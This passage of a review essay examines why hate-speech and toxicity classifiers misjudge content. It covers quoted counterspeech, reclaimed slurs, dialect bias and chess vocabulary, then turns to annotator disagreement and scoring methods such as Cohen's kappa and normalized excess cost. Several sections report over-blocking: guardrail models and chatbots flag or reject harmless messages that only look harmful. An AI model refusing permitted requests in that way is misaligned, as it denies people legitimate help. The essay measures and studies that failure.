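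HateCheck has 3,728 examples in 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful messages, and the other 11 contain harmless messages that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" contrasts with "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each label, and Röttger and colleagues dropped every example on which fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label. They also left out anything that requires context beyond the message, so missing context can't explain a wrong answer on HateCheck.

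The researchers tested two copies of BERT, which they had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning hate by quoting it | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
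| Negated hate ("No immigrant deserves to die") | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Slurs used within the group | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Harmless swearing | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| All harmless examples | 36 | 49 | 48 | 87 |
| All hateful examples | 76 | 66 | 90 | 9 |

SiftNinja's high scores on harmless messages mean little, because it also missed 91% of the hateful ones. The other three systems flagged most condemnations and nearly all negated hate. But none of the four had trouble with harmless swearing, so they weren't flagging every rude word. A plausible explanation is that tweets contain plenty of harmless swearing to learn from and far fewer quotations of hate. Röttger and colleagues therefore suggest training on more examples of the kinds the systems got wrong.

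*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hate or misinformation. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% (±5 points) of the replies to hate as hateful, and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. The researchers also asked it whether each reply used the harmful words or only mentioned them. GPT-4 mislabelled 15.8% of the replies for which it answered this question incorrectly, compared with 4.5% of those for which it answered correctly. This suggests that confusing mention with use causes many of the errors, although some replies may just be harder to understand overall.

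GPT-4 misjudged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, although quotation marks ought to help. Gligorić and colleagues had expected more errors on replies with quotation marks, because people who quote word for word tend to quote more severe language. The target of the hate also mattered. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies to hate against Jews and only 1% of the replies to hate against women.

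Smaller open models did much worse on HateCheck's condemnations. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results for Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. The three models misclassified between 77% and 94% of the condemnations that quote hate.

Guardrail models from 2025 still have the problem. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran three of them on most of HateCheck's harmless English examples and on its implicit hate, such as the claim that a group belongs in a zoo. The implicit hate contains no slurs, swearing or open insults.

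| Guardrail model | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% |

The larger Qwen3Guard made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the smaller one, so greater capability does help. PolyGuard flagged nearly all of the hateful messages but also most of the harmless ones. Individual annotators averaged 99% across the two sets, though this overstates their accuracy because HateCheck contains only examples on which most annotators agreed.

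These figures warrant some caution. Developers built all three models to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech, so some flags may be correct under that policy even though they contradict HateCheck's labels. The authors also founded or advise Tuteliq, whose approach to detecting harm resembles the one the paper recommends. But HateCheck has been public for years, and if the models were trained on it, their error rates on new examples would probably be higher.

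### Slurs used within the group

"We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you" both use the word "queer", but the rest of each sentence shows that only the second is an insult. "Hello, queers" doesn't provide that context. It is a friendly greeting between gay friends, but may be the start of an attack when a stranger shouts it outside a gay bar. To label it correctly, a classifier would need information about whether the speaker belongs to the group and how the speaker and the people addressed know each other.

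HateCheck includes only the easier cases, in which the sentence itself shows that the slur is friendly, and all four systems it tested got most of them wrong. BERT trained on the first collection of tweets correctly passed 17 of 19 friendly uses of a variant of the n-word but none of the 15 friendly uses of "queer". Trained on the second collection, it passed none of the uses of the n-word variant but 11 of the 15 uses of "queer". The samples are small, but the results nearly reversed when the training data changed, and BERT's answers seemed to depend more on the word than on how the sentence used it.

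Newer models don't show a clear improvement. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama-3 got 71% of these examples wrong and Flan-T5 48%. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of them. All these figures are for English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten other languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

Friendly insults cause a similar problem. Sabadin and colleagues recount a study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) of tweets by prominent American drag queens. A widely used toxicity scorer rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues describe the drag queens' mock rudeness as a way of coping with hostility, but a scorer that ignores context rates it as hostile.

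A platform could supply some of the missing facts by recording its users' race and sexuality, but many users would have good reason to refuse. Those facts still wouldn't be enough, because gay people can also insult each other.

### Dialect

Perspective once gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, the two sentences can mean the same thing. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show what happens when a classifier, or the people who label its training data, don't account for how speakers of a dialect use a phrase. The wording often reveals the dialect, so the classifier needs labels from people who took the dialect into account, not information about the writer.

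Sap and colleagues studied two large collections of tweets that many researchers had used to train classifiers. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second classifier's rates for the label "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%.

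Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first classifier was right about 94% of the tweets in African American English and only 88% of those in white-aligned English. Accuracy in African American English could be that high even though the classifier got 46% of the inoffensive tweets wrong, because very few tweets in the dialect were labeled "inoffensive". With errors on only 6% of all tweets in the dialect, at most about one in eight can have had that label. A program that called every tweet in the dialect offensive would have scored nearly as well. The collection was skewed partly because its creators had searched Twitter for words from a database of hate terms.

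The 46% may be too low because it relies on the annotators' labels. If the annotators and the classifier both mistook a harmless tweet for an offensive one, the error counted as a success. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. Tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive". This comparison doesn't depend on annotators' labels, but it assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets.

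To test whether annotators' ignorance of the dialect was to blame, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Annotators given no extra information judged that tweets in African American English could offend somebody 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% for other annotators who were first told the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% when the instructions asked people to consider the author's likely race. The words hadn't changed, so the labels depended partly on what the annotators knew. But three quarters of the annotators were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

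The classifiers in this study are far older than any a developer would choose today, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. But a stronger model doesn't help every community equally. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well guardrail models rank implicit hate above harmless look-alikes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across nine languages, the smaller Qwen3Guard model averaged 0.65 and the larger one 0.81. In Arabic, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54.

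The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi examples, the lowest rate for any language, but it missed 77% of the implicit hate in Hindi, the highest rate. Measuring only false positives would have made the model seem to work best for Hindi speakers.

### Chess and other specialist vocabulary

In June 2020, YouTube blocked the channel of Antonio Radić, who makes videos about chess, because of "harmful and dangerous" content. It restored the channel within 24 hours and gave no specific reason. Radić guessed that talk of black against white had caused the block, but YouTube never confirmed this. *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020) tested whether classifiers could make such a mistake.

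Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels on YouTube. The classifier trained on tweets flagged 1.25% of the comments, and the one trained on posts from a white supremacist forum flagged 0.43%. In a random sample of 1,000 flagged comments, 82.4% were not hate speech, 11.9% were, and 5.7% were impossible to decide. One of the harmless comments began "White's attack on Black is brutal."

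The 82.4% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless comments that were flagged. In a separate check of 100 flags from the Twitter-trained classifier, 87 were wrong. Since the classifier flagged 1.25% of all comments, it wrongly flagged about 1.1% of them. It correctly let nearly 99% of the harmless comments pass, but there were so many comments that it still made about 7,400 wrong flags.

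Most of the flags were wrong partly because chess fans post very little hate speech. When real cases are that rare, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate will produce mostly false alarms, even if nobody mentions black and white. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh didn't run the classifiers on another harmless subject, such as cooking, so their figures can't show how many false alarms the chess vocabulary caused. Judging by their examples, it probably caused some.

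The missing fact here, that the comments are about chess, is easy to supply, unlike a speaker's race or sexuality. The comments often mention a queen or a rook, and the video's title would usually show that the subject is chess.

### Fiction and alarming questions

A pupil hands in a story in which a character says, "Tonight I'll burn the school down." The pupil isn't threatening anyone, and a classifier that reads the whole story has the context to recognize this. If the school's software scores each sentence separately, that context is lost. But knowing that a text is fiction doesn't always determine the right label, because a violent story about a named classmate can frighten that classmate.

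Questions to chatbots raise the same difficulty. Anyone who knows the term can tell that "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program. "How many sleeping pills are dangerous?" could come from a nurse, a worried parent, a novelist or someone who intends to take them, and no one can tell which from the question alone. Rejecting harmless requests is called over-blocking. XSTest, a well-known test suite, was designed to find chatbots that do this. It consists of safe questions that sound dangerous, along with unsafe ones for contrast. A guardrail model that screens questions before the chatbot sees them can also over-block.

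How often a guardrail model blocks harmless messages also depends on the operator's choices. Qwen3Guard sorts messages into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The smaller version labeled 41% of the harmless English examples "unsafe". When Sabadin and colleagues also counted "controversial" as a flag, the share rose to between 78% and 85% in ten of their eleven languages, including English. Those examples come from hate speech tests, so the figures don't measure how often the model would reject an ordinary question. But they show that an operator who treats "controversial" messages as unsafe may block most harmless messages that look harmful.

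### How often does the conversation change the label?

If context decides so many labels, giving a classifier the previous message should make it more accurate. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues tested this in *Toxicity Detection* (2020), using comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. In one of their examples, the comment "Great argument!" looks friendly on its own, but it is a reply to a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid".

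Two separate groups of annotators first labeled the same 250 comments for toxicity. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labeled toxic only by the group that saw the context, and four only by the group that didn't.

The effect is large relative to the number of toxic comments, which was very small. The group with context labelled 16 comments toxic, nine of which the other group had labelled harmless. It also labelled harmless four of the 11 comments that the group without context had labelled toxic. A moderator looking mainly for toxic comments would get a very different list with context than without it. The true effect could be smaller, since only three people per group judged each comment, and two such groups would disagree on some comments even if they saw the same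 thing.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them with context, and trained a range of classifiers with and without the previous comment. To their surprise, they found no evidence that context helped. A follow-up study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), attributes this to the test data, in which comments whose label depends on context are so rare that classifying them correctly hardly changes the overall score. Any benefit may show up only on a set with many such comments. A school that compared two classifiers by their overall scores could easily conclude that context is useless, even though it matters for exactly the messages the school is worried about.

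A single earlier comment is also not much context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had tried showing annotators more of the discussion, but the annotators then tended to ignore all of it. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), a position paper, argues that context is part of what toxicity means, so labels should apply to a message to a particular audience in a particular setting. If this is right, a score for the words alone is at best an average over settings, like the 3% for the Monday message.

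### Classifiers that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier needs new labels and more training whenever the rule changes. With a language model, the operator can instead write the rule in plain language and give it to the classifier with each message. When the school decided in October to count any message about burning the building as a threat, it could have added that rule to its policy and enforced it the same afternoon.

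*AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) argues that this design removes a problem that has held moderation back for years. Willner has worked in the field for nearly two decades and co-founded Zentropi, a company that sells such a system. To demonstrate it, he built a classifier that blocks requests to undress or sexualise real people in photos, which users of the chatbot Grok had been making in large numbers. He described what he wanted to catch, supplied real requests from X, and had a working version in about an hour. It blocks euphemisms such as "reveal what's hidden" but not requests for new pictures of fictional characters. If it makes mistakes, the operator can edit the policy instead of retraining a model.

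The underlying model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and is free to download. According to Willner, it applies written policies as accurately as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and runs in under a fifth of a second on a single consumer graphics card. He claims that even the most advanced general models tend to classify by the standards they learned in safety training, whereas Zentropi trained CoPE to follow the policy's text.

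Models seem to apply different standards. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that language models often disagree markedly about the same content. The Dominican Republic Post's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, describes a 2025 study in which University of Pennsylvania researchers compared seven moderation systems. Mistral's often gave scores close to the maximum of 1, while OpenAI's tended to score much lower in many categories, sometimes less than half as high as other systems. Different scores don't always lead to different decisions, because an operator can set a lower threshold for a system that scores low. But someone who switches systems and keeps the old threshold has changed the rule without recording the change, whereas a written policy at least shows what rule was intended.

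There is little evidence for Willner's own classifier. He hadn't tested it on a second dataset and expected it to be somewhat less accurate on different examples. His example also favours the method, because a request to undress the woman in a photo means much the same thing whoever types it. Willner acknowledges that the method may not suit highly subjective categories, that a machine may not be able to apply a rule like "this feels creepy", and that performance in other languages is hard to confirm.

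Experiments with older models suggest that a written rule helps if it covers the case in question. Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 got most of HateCheck's condemnations of hate wrong across a range of definitions of hate speech. Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-4 how using hateful language differs from mentioning it, and that mentioning it doesn't make a text hateful. They also gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of replies to hate that it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.55%, while its recall on real hate fell only from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 was also a stronger model than the other three, so the instructions can't explain all of the difference between their results. But GPT-4 also improved on its own earlier result, which suggests that a policy should spell out its exceptions rather than leave the model to infer them from a general definition.

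Those instructions worked because the replies contained the evidence that GPT-4 needed. A policy can't supply facts that are missing from the input. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult who sends this to a 13-year-old may be grooming the child, while an older sibling may be planning a surprise present. Even if a policy explained this distinction clearly, a classifier given only the message would have to guess who sent it. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, which makes it hard to find out how often classifiers guess wrong.

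The operator can add facts to the input, such as the sender's age or the earlier messages. This means analysing more of people's private conversations, a drawback that Sabadin and colleagues admit their own proposal has. It also works only for facts that somebody has recorded. The school's policy could permit jokes about burning the building down and forbid threats to do it, but its database would have no record of whether the Monday message was a joke or a threat.

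## What counts as an error when people disagree about the label?

Suppose the school's vendor shows the Monday message to ten annotators. Six call it a threat and four call it harmless, so the vendor records "threat". All ten call "I've got a knife and I'm coming for you at lunch" a threat, and the vendor records the same label. Both messages now count as equally certain threats in the test set.

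Scoring by majority vote distorts the test because it can both create errors and hide them. The vendor counts an error if a classifier passes the Monday message and a success if it flags it, although four people in ten would have passed the message and would object to flagging it.

The label also depends on which annotators happen to be chosen. If 60% of all possible annotators would call the message a threat, a majority of a random panel of five would do so only 68% of the time. If 90% would call it a threat, that figure rises to 99%.

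### Carelessness, ambiguity and viewpoint

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when an annotator misreads a message or clicks the wrong button. Some comes from real ambiguity, as when the words could be either a joke or a threat. Some comes from differences of viewpoint, as when two annotators agree that a pupil was joking but only one thinks such jokes are acceptable. More annotators can outvote careless mistakes, and more context can settle some ambiguity. When viewpoints differ, somebody has to decide whose opinion counts.

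Researchers can't tell from a 6–4 vote alone why annotators disagreed, so they need extra evidence. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset built to provide it. Four annotators labeled how pairs of sentences relate to each other and explained every label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label that no annotator judged valid in the second round is probably a mistake, while two conflicting labels that were both judged valid suggest real ambiguity.

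Carelessness seems to cause only a minority of disagreements between annotators. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier analyses attribute most disagreement to systematic causes such as ambiguity and missing context. Experts also disagree: in a study cited in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts. In another study cited there, giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement.

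The choice of annotators can also change the labels without changing how the systems rank. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that pools of annotators differ greatly on individual items, but that these differences do not show up in small leaderboards. A vendor could therefore pick the same "best" classifier with either pool, even if the two pools labelled many pupils' messages differently.

### Agreement beyond chance

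Two annotators who both call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time, even if they never agree on a threat. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each of two annotators flags 10 of 100 messages, and they flag five of the same ones. They agree on those five and on 85 harmless messages, or 90% in all. By chance, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so:

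κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If each had flagged 50 messages and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category is much more common than the other, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists among the known paradoxes of agreement statistics.

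The raw percentage can be more misleading when the category that matters is rare. Gordon and colleagues mention a collection of about 24,000 tweets for which the labelling service reported 92% agreement. Only 5% of the tweets were called hate speech by a majority of their annotators, and only 1.3% by all of them. The annotators mostly agreed about harmless tweets, but at least one dissented on nearly three quarters of the tweets that a majority called hateful.

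### Scoring a classifier against individual opinions

Gordon and colleagues proposed comparing a classifier's decision with each annotator's opinion instead of the majority's. But an annotator's recorded label may be a mistake, so they first tried to estimate each person's stable opinion. They defined this as the label the person would give most often after judging the same item many times without remembering earlier answers.

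In a large public collection of online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, four to ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and some unknowingly judged the same comment twice. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability p, their two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people who judged a comment twice contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of about 17.6%.

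For a comment with a 6–4 vote, the estimated share of people whose stable opinion is "toxic" is then:

(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

Removing the noise turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35. About a third of people would still disagree with the majority after careful thought, so no classifier that gives one answer can agree with everyone.

Gordon and colleagues then drew ten stable opinions for each comment and scored a classifier against all of them. The classifier was built on a popular design from a public competition on this dataset. The table compares it with a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

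| | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real model, individual opinions | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Always the majority's answer, individual opinions | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The model's precision hardly changed, but its recall fell from 83% to 50%. The last row shows why. Even a classifier that always agrees with the majority finds only 49% of the "toxic" opinions. The other half must be about comments that most people consider harmless, and majority labels remove all of those opinions from the test.

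A classifier could beat the recall and ROC AUC in the last row, which Gordon and colleagues treat as the best that any classifier could do. It can always raise its recall by flagging more comments, and the real model's recall was slightly higher than the imaginary classifier's. ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments, but the imaginary classifier answers only yes or no. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would get a higher ROC AUC than 0.734.

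The size of the correction is uncertain too. When Gordon and colleagues estimated people's inconsistency from patterns across annotators instead of repeated judgements, the corrected score was 0.806 rather than 0.734. They also tested the method on comments that the same person had judged at least three times. There, the correction closed only 35.5% of the gap between the measured ROC AUC and the value based on people's usual answers.

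The contrast between tasks is easier to trust. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would match 99.7% of stable opinions about which sense of a word a sentence uses, 91.1% about what a small photograph shows, 79.5% about adult content on web pages, and 62.6% about the credibility of articles. Majority labels work well when most people interpret an item the same way, but badly when people are judging what is acceptable or believable.

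As with sarcasm, the right label depends on what the classifier is for. Dissenting opinions matter when a platform wants to know how many readers a comment offends, but not when four annotators guess wrong about whether a pupil intends to burn the school down.

### Predicting how people will split

A classifier could instead predict how people would split, so that the school's staff would see "60% of people would call this a threat" and know the case is contested. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition on this in 2025, and 15 teams submitted predictions. One of the datasets was Jang and Frassinelli's Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, where outside raters score replies for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and the other person replies "hi". Four raters gave the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2.

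The organisers measured how far, on average, a team's predicted ratings would have to move to match the real spread. The best system was off by 0.75 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.17 for always predicting the most common spread and 1.54 for random guessing. On a second dataset, of ironic posts in nine languages, the best system's estimate of the share of people who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for always predicting the most common spread.

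Predicting how a particular person would label a text was harder. On the irony dataset, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped far more than their age, gender or other demographic details. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, which makes the task easier than predicting labels from new people.

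Ni and colleagues tested whether language models can predict disagreement without many human labels, using hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Some of the models had been trained to reason at length on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. On the items that divided people most, these reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step helped, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause of their poor results.

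Ni and colleagues read 40 of the answers to find an explanation. In 85% of these cases, the reasoning models' answers focused on the annotation guidelines and relied on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way. The ordinary models' answers focused more on differences in people's backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may make a model more likely to treat this task as having one too.

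None of the models did well on the hardest cases. On the contested hate speech posts, the best language model misjudged the share of "hate speech" votes by an average of 17.0 percentage points. Someone who knew that all the posts were contested could have done better by answering "half" every time, which would have been off by at most 16.7 points because the true share always lay between a third and two thirds.

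These models date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent evidence is mixed. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that language models are less certain about questions where human annotators agree less. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared the spread of human and model judgements and, judging by its title, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They could both be right, because a model can be less certain about a hard question and still mispredict how people's answers will split.

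### Are mistakes on contested cases cheap?

Toxicity classifiers look much worse after Gordon and colleagues' correction, but much better under the method in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026), which uses votes on comments from the same Jigsaw collection. Kang and Mussmann argue that an error on a contested case should count for less, because either answer is defensible when annotators split 6–4, while a mistake on a 10–0 case is a clear failure.

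They weight each example by the logarithm of its votes, adding one to each side so that a unanimous vote doesn't give an infinite weight:

Δ = log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

The sign of Δ gives the majority label, and its size gives the cost of getting that label wrong. A 10–0 vote has a weight of log 11 = 2.40, and a 6–4 vote has a weight of log(7/5) = 0.34. One mistake on a unanimous case thus costs about as much as seven on 6–4 cases. Normalized excess cost (NEC) is the share of the total weight that falls on misclassified examples:

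NEC = Σ |Δ| over the misclassified examples / Σ |Δ| over all examples

Suppose a test has 80 unanimous messages and 20 with a 6–4 vote, for a total weight of about 199. A classifier that makes five mistakes has an error rate of 5%, whichever messages it gets wrong. Its NEC is 5 × 0.34 / 199, or 0.8%, if all five mistakes are on contested messages, and 6% if they are all on unanimous ones.

Kang and Mussmann calculated both figures for several tasks:

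| Task and model | Source of the weights | Error rate | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, word frequencies | Human votes | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa without fine-tuning | Human votes | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Toxic comments, fine-tuned RoBERTa | Human votes | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys in photographs | Human votes | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| High blood pressure | Distance from the diagnostic threshold | 21.7% | 14.8% |
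| Wild or cultivated plants in photographs | A language model's ratings | 11.7% | 10.4% |

When each mistake is weighted by how clear the example is, the error rate for toxic comments falls to about a third of its unweighted value, so most of the mistakes fall on comments that divided people. For plants, the weighting barely changes the error rate. The classifier may make mistakes on clear and unclear plants alike, but the weights may also be poor, because they come from a language model's ratings of how clear each picture is. When Kang and Mussmann compared such ratings with human votes on toxic comments, the two measures of clarity were almost unrelated.

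Other research supports the claim that errors concentrate in contested cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation and a language model judged the same turns. On a yes-or-no question, the model scored 0.93 where all five people agreed and 0.755 where the most popular answer had only a plurality. Kang and Mussmann also cite an earlier study with 100 labels per example, in which models were nearly perfect where people agreed and no better than chance where they disagreed.

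But an NEC of 1.8%, the best classifiers' result, is only about a third lower than the 2.7% or so that a program would get by never flagging anything. RoBERTa without fine-tuning, at 3.3%, does worse than that program. The 2.7% is inferred from one of Kang and Mussmann's training methods, which failed on the toxic comments and produced a model that gave practically the same answer every time, with an NEC of 97.3%. Since most comments are harmless, that answer must have been "toxic". Every comment is misclassified by exactly one of the two constant answers, so their NECs add up to 100%.

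Toxic comments are rare and more contested than harmless ones, so missing them has little effect on NEC. Across the methods they tried on toxic comments, Kang and Mussmann found almost no correlation between NEC and a version of the F-score that emphasises recall. They warn that a developer who optimises such an F-score may do badly on clear cases. A developer who optimises NEC may instead neglect toxic comments.

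The exact figure also depends on the formula. Using entropy to measure how divided the votes are lowers it from 1.8% to 0.9%. The weight also depends on the number of annotators, and a 4–0 vote counts as much as a 9–1 vote because both give log 5. But the ranking of methods barely changes between the vote-based formulas, and it is nearly the same as the ranking by ordinary error rate. NEC therefore affects how good a toxicity classifier appears more than which one a developer would choose.

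Kang and Mussmann hoped the weights would also improve training, for example by giving unanimous examples more influence on the model. They tried several methods, but none consistently beat ordinary training on the real datasets.

### Doubt about the label and harm from the mistake

A split vote shows that people are unsure about the label or hold different views, but it doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a pupil writes, "Nobody will have to put up with me after Friday." Six annotators read this as a possible suicide threat and four as a remark about changing schools. On Kang and Mussmann's scale, the penalty for missing the possible threat is 0.34. The penalty for missing a mild insult that all ten annotators recognise is 2.40, even though the insult might only upset someone for an afternoon, while missing a suicide threat could lead to a death.

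The mistake is in using votes as a substitute for Δ, not in their general formula, which defines Δ as the difference in value between the two possible decisions. That difference is small only when both decisions would turn out about equally well. If a missed suicide threat is far worse than an unnecessary conversation with a counsellor, even a 40% chance of a real threat makes the conversation clearly the better choice.

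Annotator agreement works best as a substitute for harm when the harm consists of people's reactions. If a joke offends four readers in ten, leaving it up probably does less harm than leaving up one that offends all ten. Even then, the four may have a good reason to be offended that the other six don't share. Kang and Mussmann warn that treating errors on contested cases as less serious could excuse bad performance on messages about marginalised groups, whose members may be underrepresented among the annotators. They recommend using a diverse pool of annotators and checking whether low agreement is concentrated in particular groups.

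They also acknowledge that their method assumes a link between agreement and importance. The weights don't have to be exact, but cases with higher weights must matter more, which isn't true in the suicide example. They say the votes can be replaced with a better measure of harm where one exists, such as the effect on users or legal liability. For a school, that would mean asking the counsellor how bad each mistake would be, separately from asking annotators what the message means.

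### Where people agree and models still fail

Even if mistakes did little harm in cases where people disagree about the label, developers would have to check that their classifier's mistakes fall on those cases. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that they don't always. Its benchmark has 300 short scenarios, written by researchers, in which a speaker says something indirect. Each gives a few sentences of context, the relationship between speaker and listener, and the remark. The task is to say which of eight emotions the speaker mainly feels.

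The scenarios cover five kinds of indirect speech, with 60 of each. Fifteen students at Kenyon College in Ohio labelled them, with three students assigned to each kind. All three chose the same emotion in 14% of scenarios, two of the three agreed in 54%, and all three chose differently in 31%. In one scenario, a programmer's mistake has wiped out most of a day's work and a teammate says, "Well, that went... great." All three students chose sadness. In another, someone whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says "don't worry about me". One student chose sadness, one chose surprise and one chose joy.

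Chun and colleagues then tested seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows the students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), and the models' average accuracy.

| Kind of indirect speech | Human agreement (kappa) | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm and irony | 0.25 | 15.2% |
| Passive aggression | 0.22 | 16.0% |
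| Strategic politeness | 0.20 | 25.5% |
| Mixed signals | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| Deflection | 0.06 | 21.2% |

The models did worst on sarcasm, where the students agreed most. Chun and colleagues conclude that the models' errors reflect a different kind of failure and don't simply mirror human uncertainty. If that is right, a developer can't assume that people would find a classifier's mistakes understandable.

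The evidence for this is thin, however. A different group of students labelled each kind of speech, so the three who labelled sarcasm may simply have thought alike. The uncertainty ranges for human agreement also overlap widely, although agreement on deflection was clearly lower than on sarcasm. And the task was to name an emotion, not to detect sarcasm, so a model could recognise that "great" was sarcastic and still be marked wrong for answering "anger" instead of "sadness". In ten cases, models gave "sarcasm" as the emotion, which the researchers converted to "disgust".

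The overall gap between people and models is also smaller than it first appears. Chun and colleagues compare the best model's accuracy of 25% with a human figure of 54%. But the 54% is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of the three students agreed, which isn't a measure of accuracy. A pair of students chose the same emotion only 32% of the time.

The models' scores are also hard to interpret. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, but "surprise" was the correct answer in 23% of scenarios, so a program that always answered "surprise" would have beaten six of the seven models. Some models also lost points for formatting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came last with 13%, but the software couldn't read 37% of its answers and counted them as wrong. About 21% of its readable answers were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them examples made little difference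 to average accuracy.

CEI therefore doesn't refute the finding that models do better where people agree. The study of conversations compared clear and contested items within one task, while Chun and colleagues compared kinds of speech. A model could do badly on sarcasm in general and still do better on obvious sarcasm than on subtle sarcasm. The most direct test would compare the models' accuracy on the 43 scenarios with unanimous labels and on the 94 with three different labels. Chun and colleagues have published the individual labels and the models' answers, so other researchers can run this test.

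## How are failures under distribution shift measured?

Even a test whose labels everyone accepts describes only the data it came from. Suppose the vendor's classifier is right about 93% of the messages in the vendor's own test set. The school then labels a sample of its pupils' messages and finds that the classifier is right about only 80% of them. The simplest measure of this failure is the performance gap:

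gap = accuracy on data like the training data − accuracy on the new data

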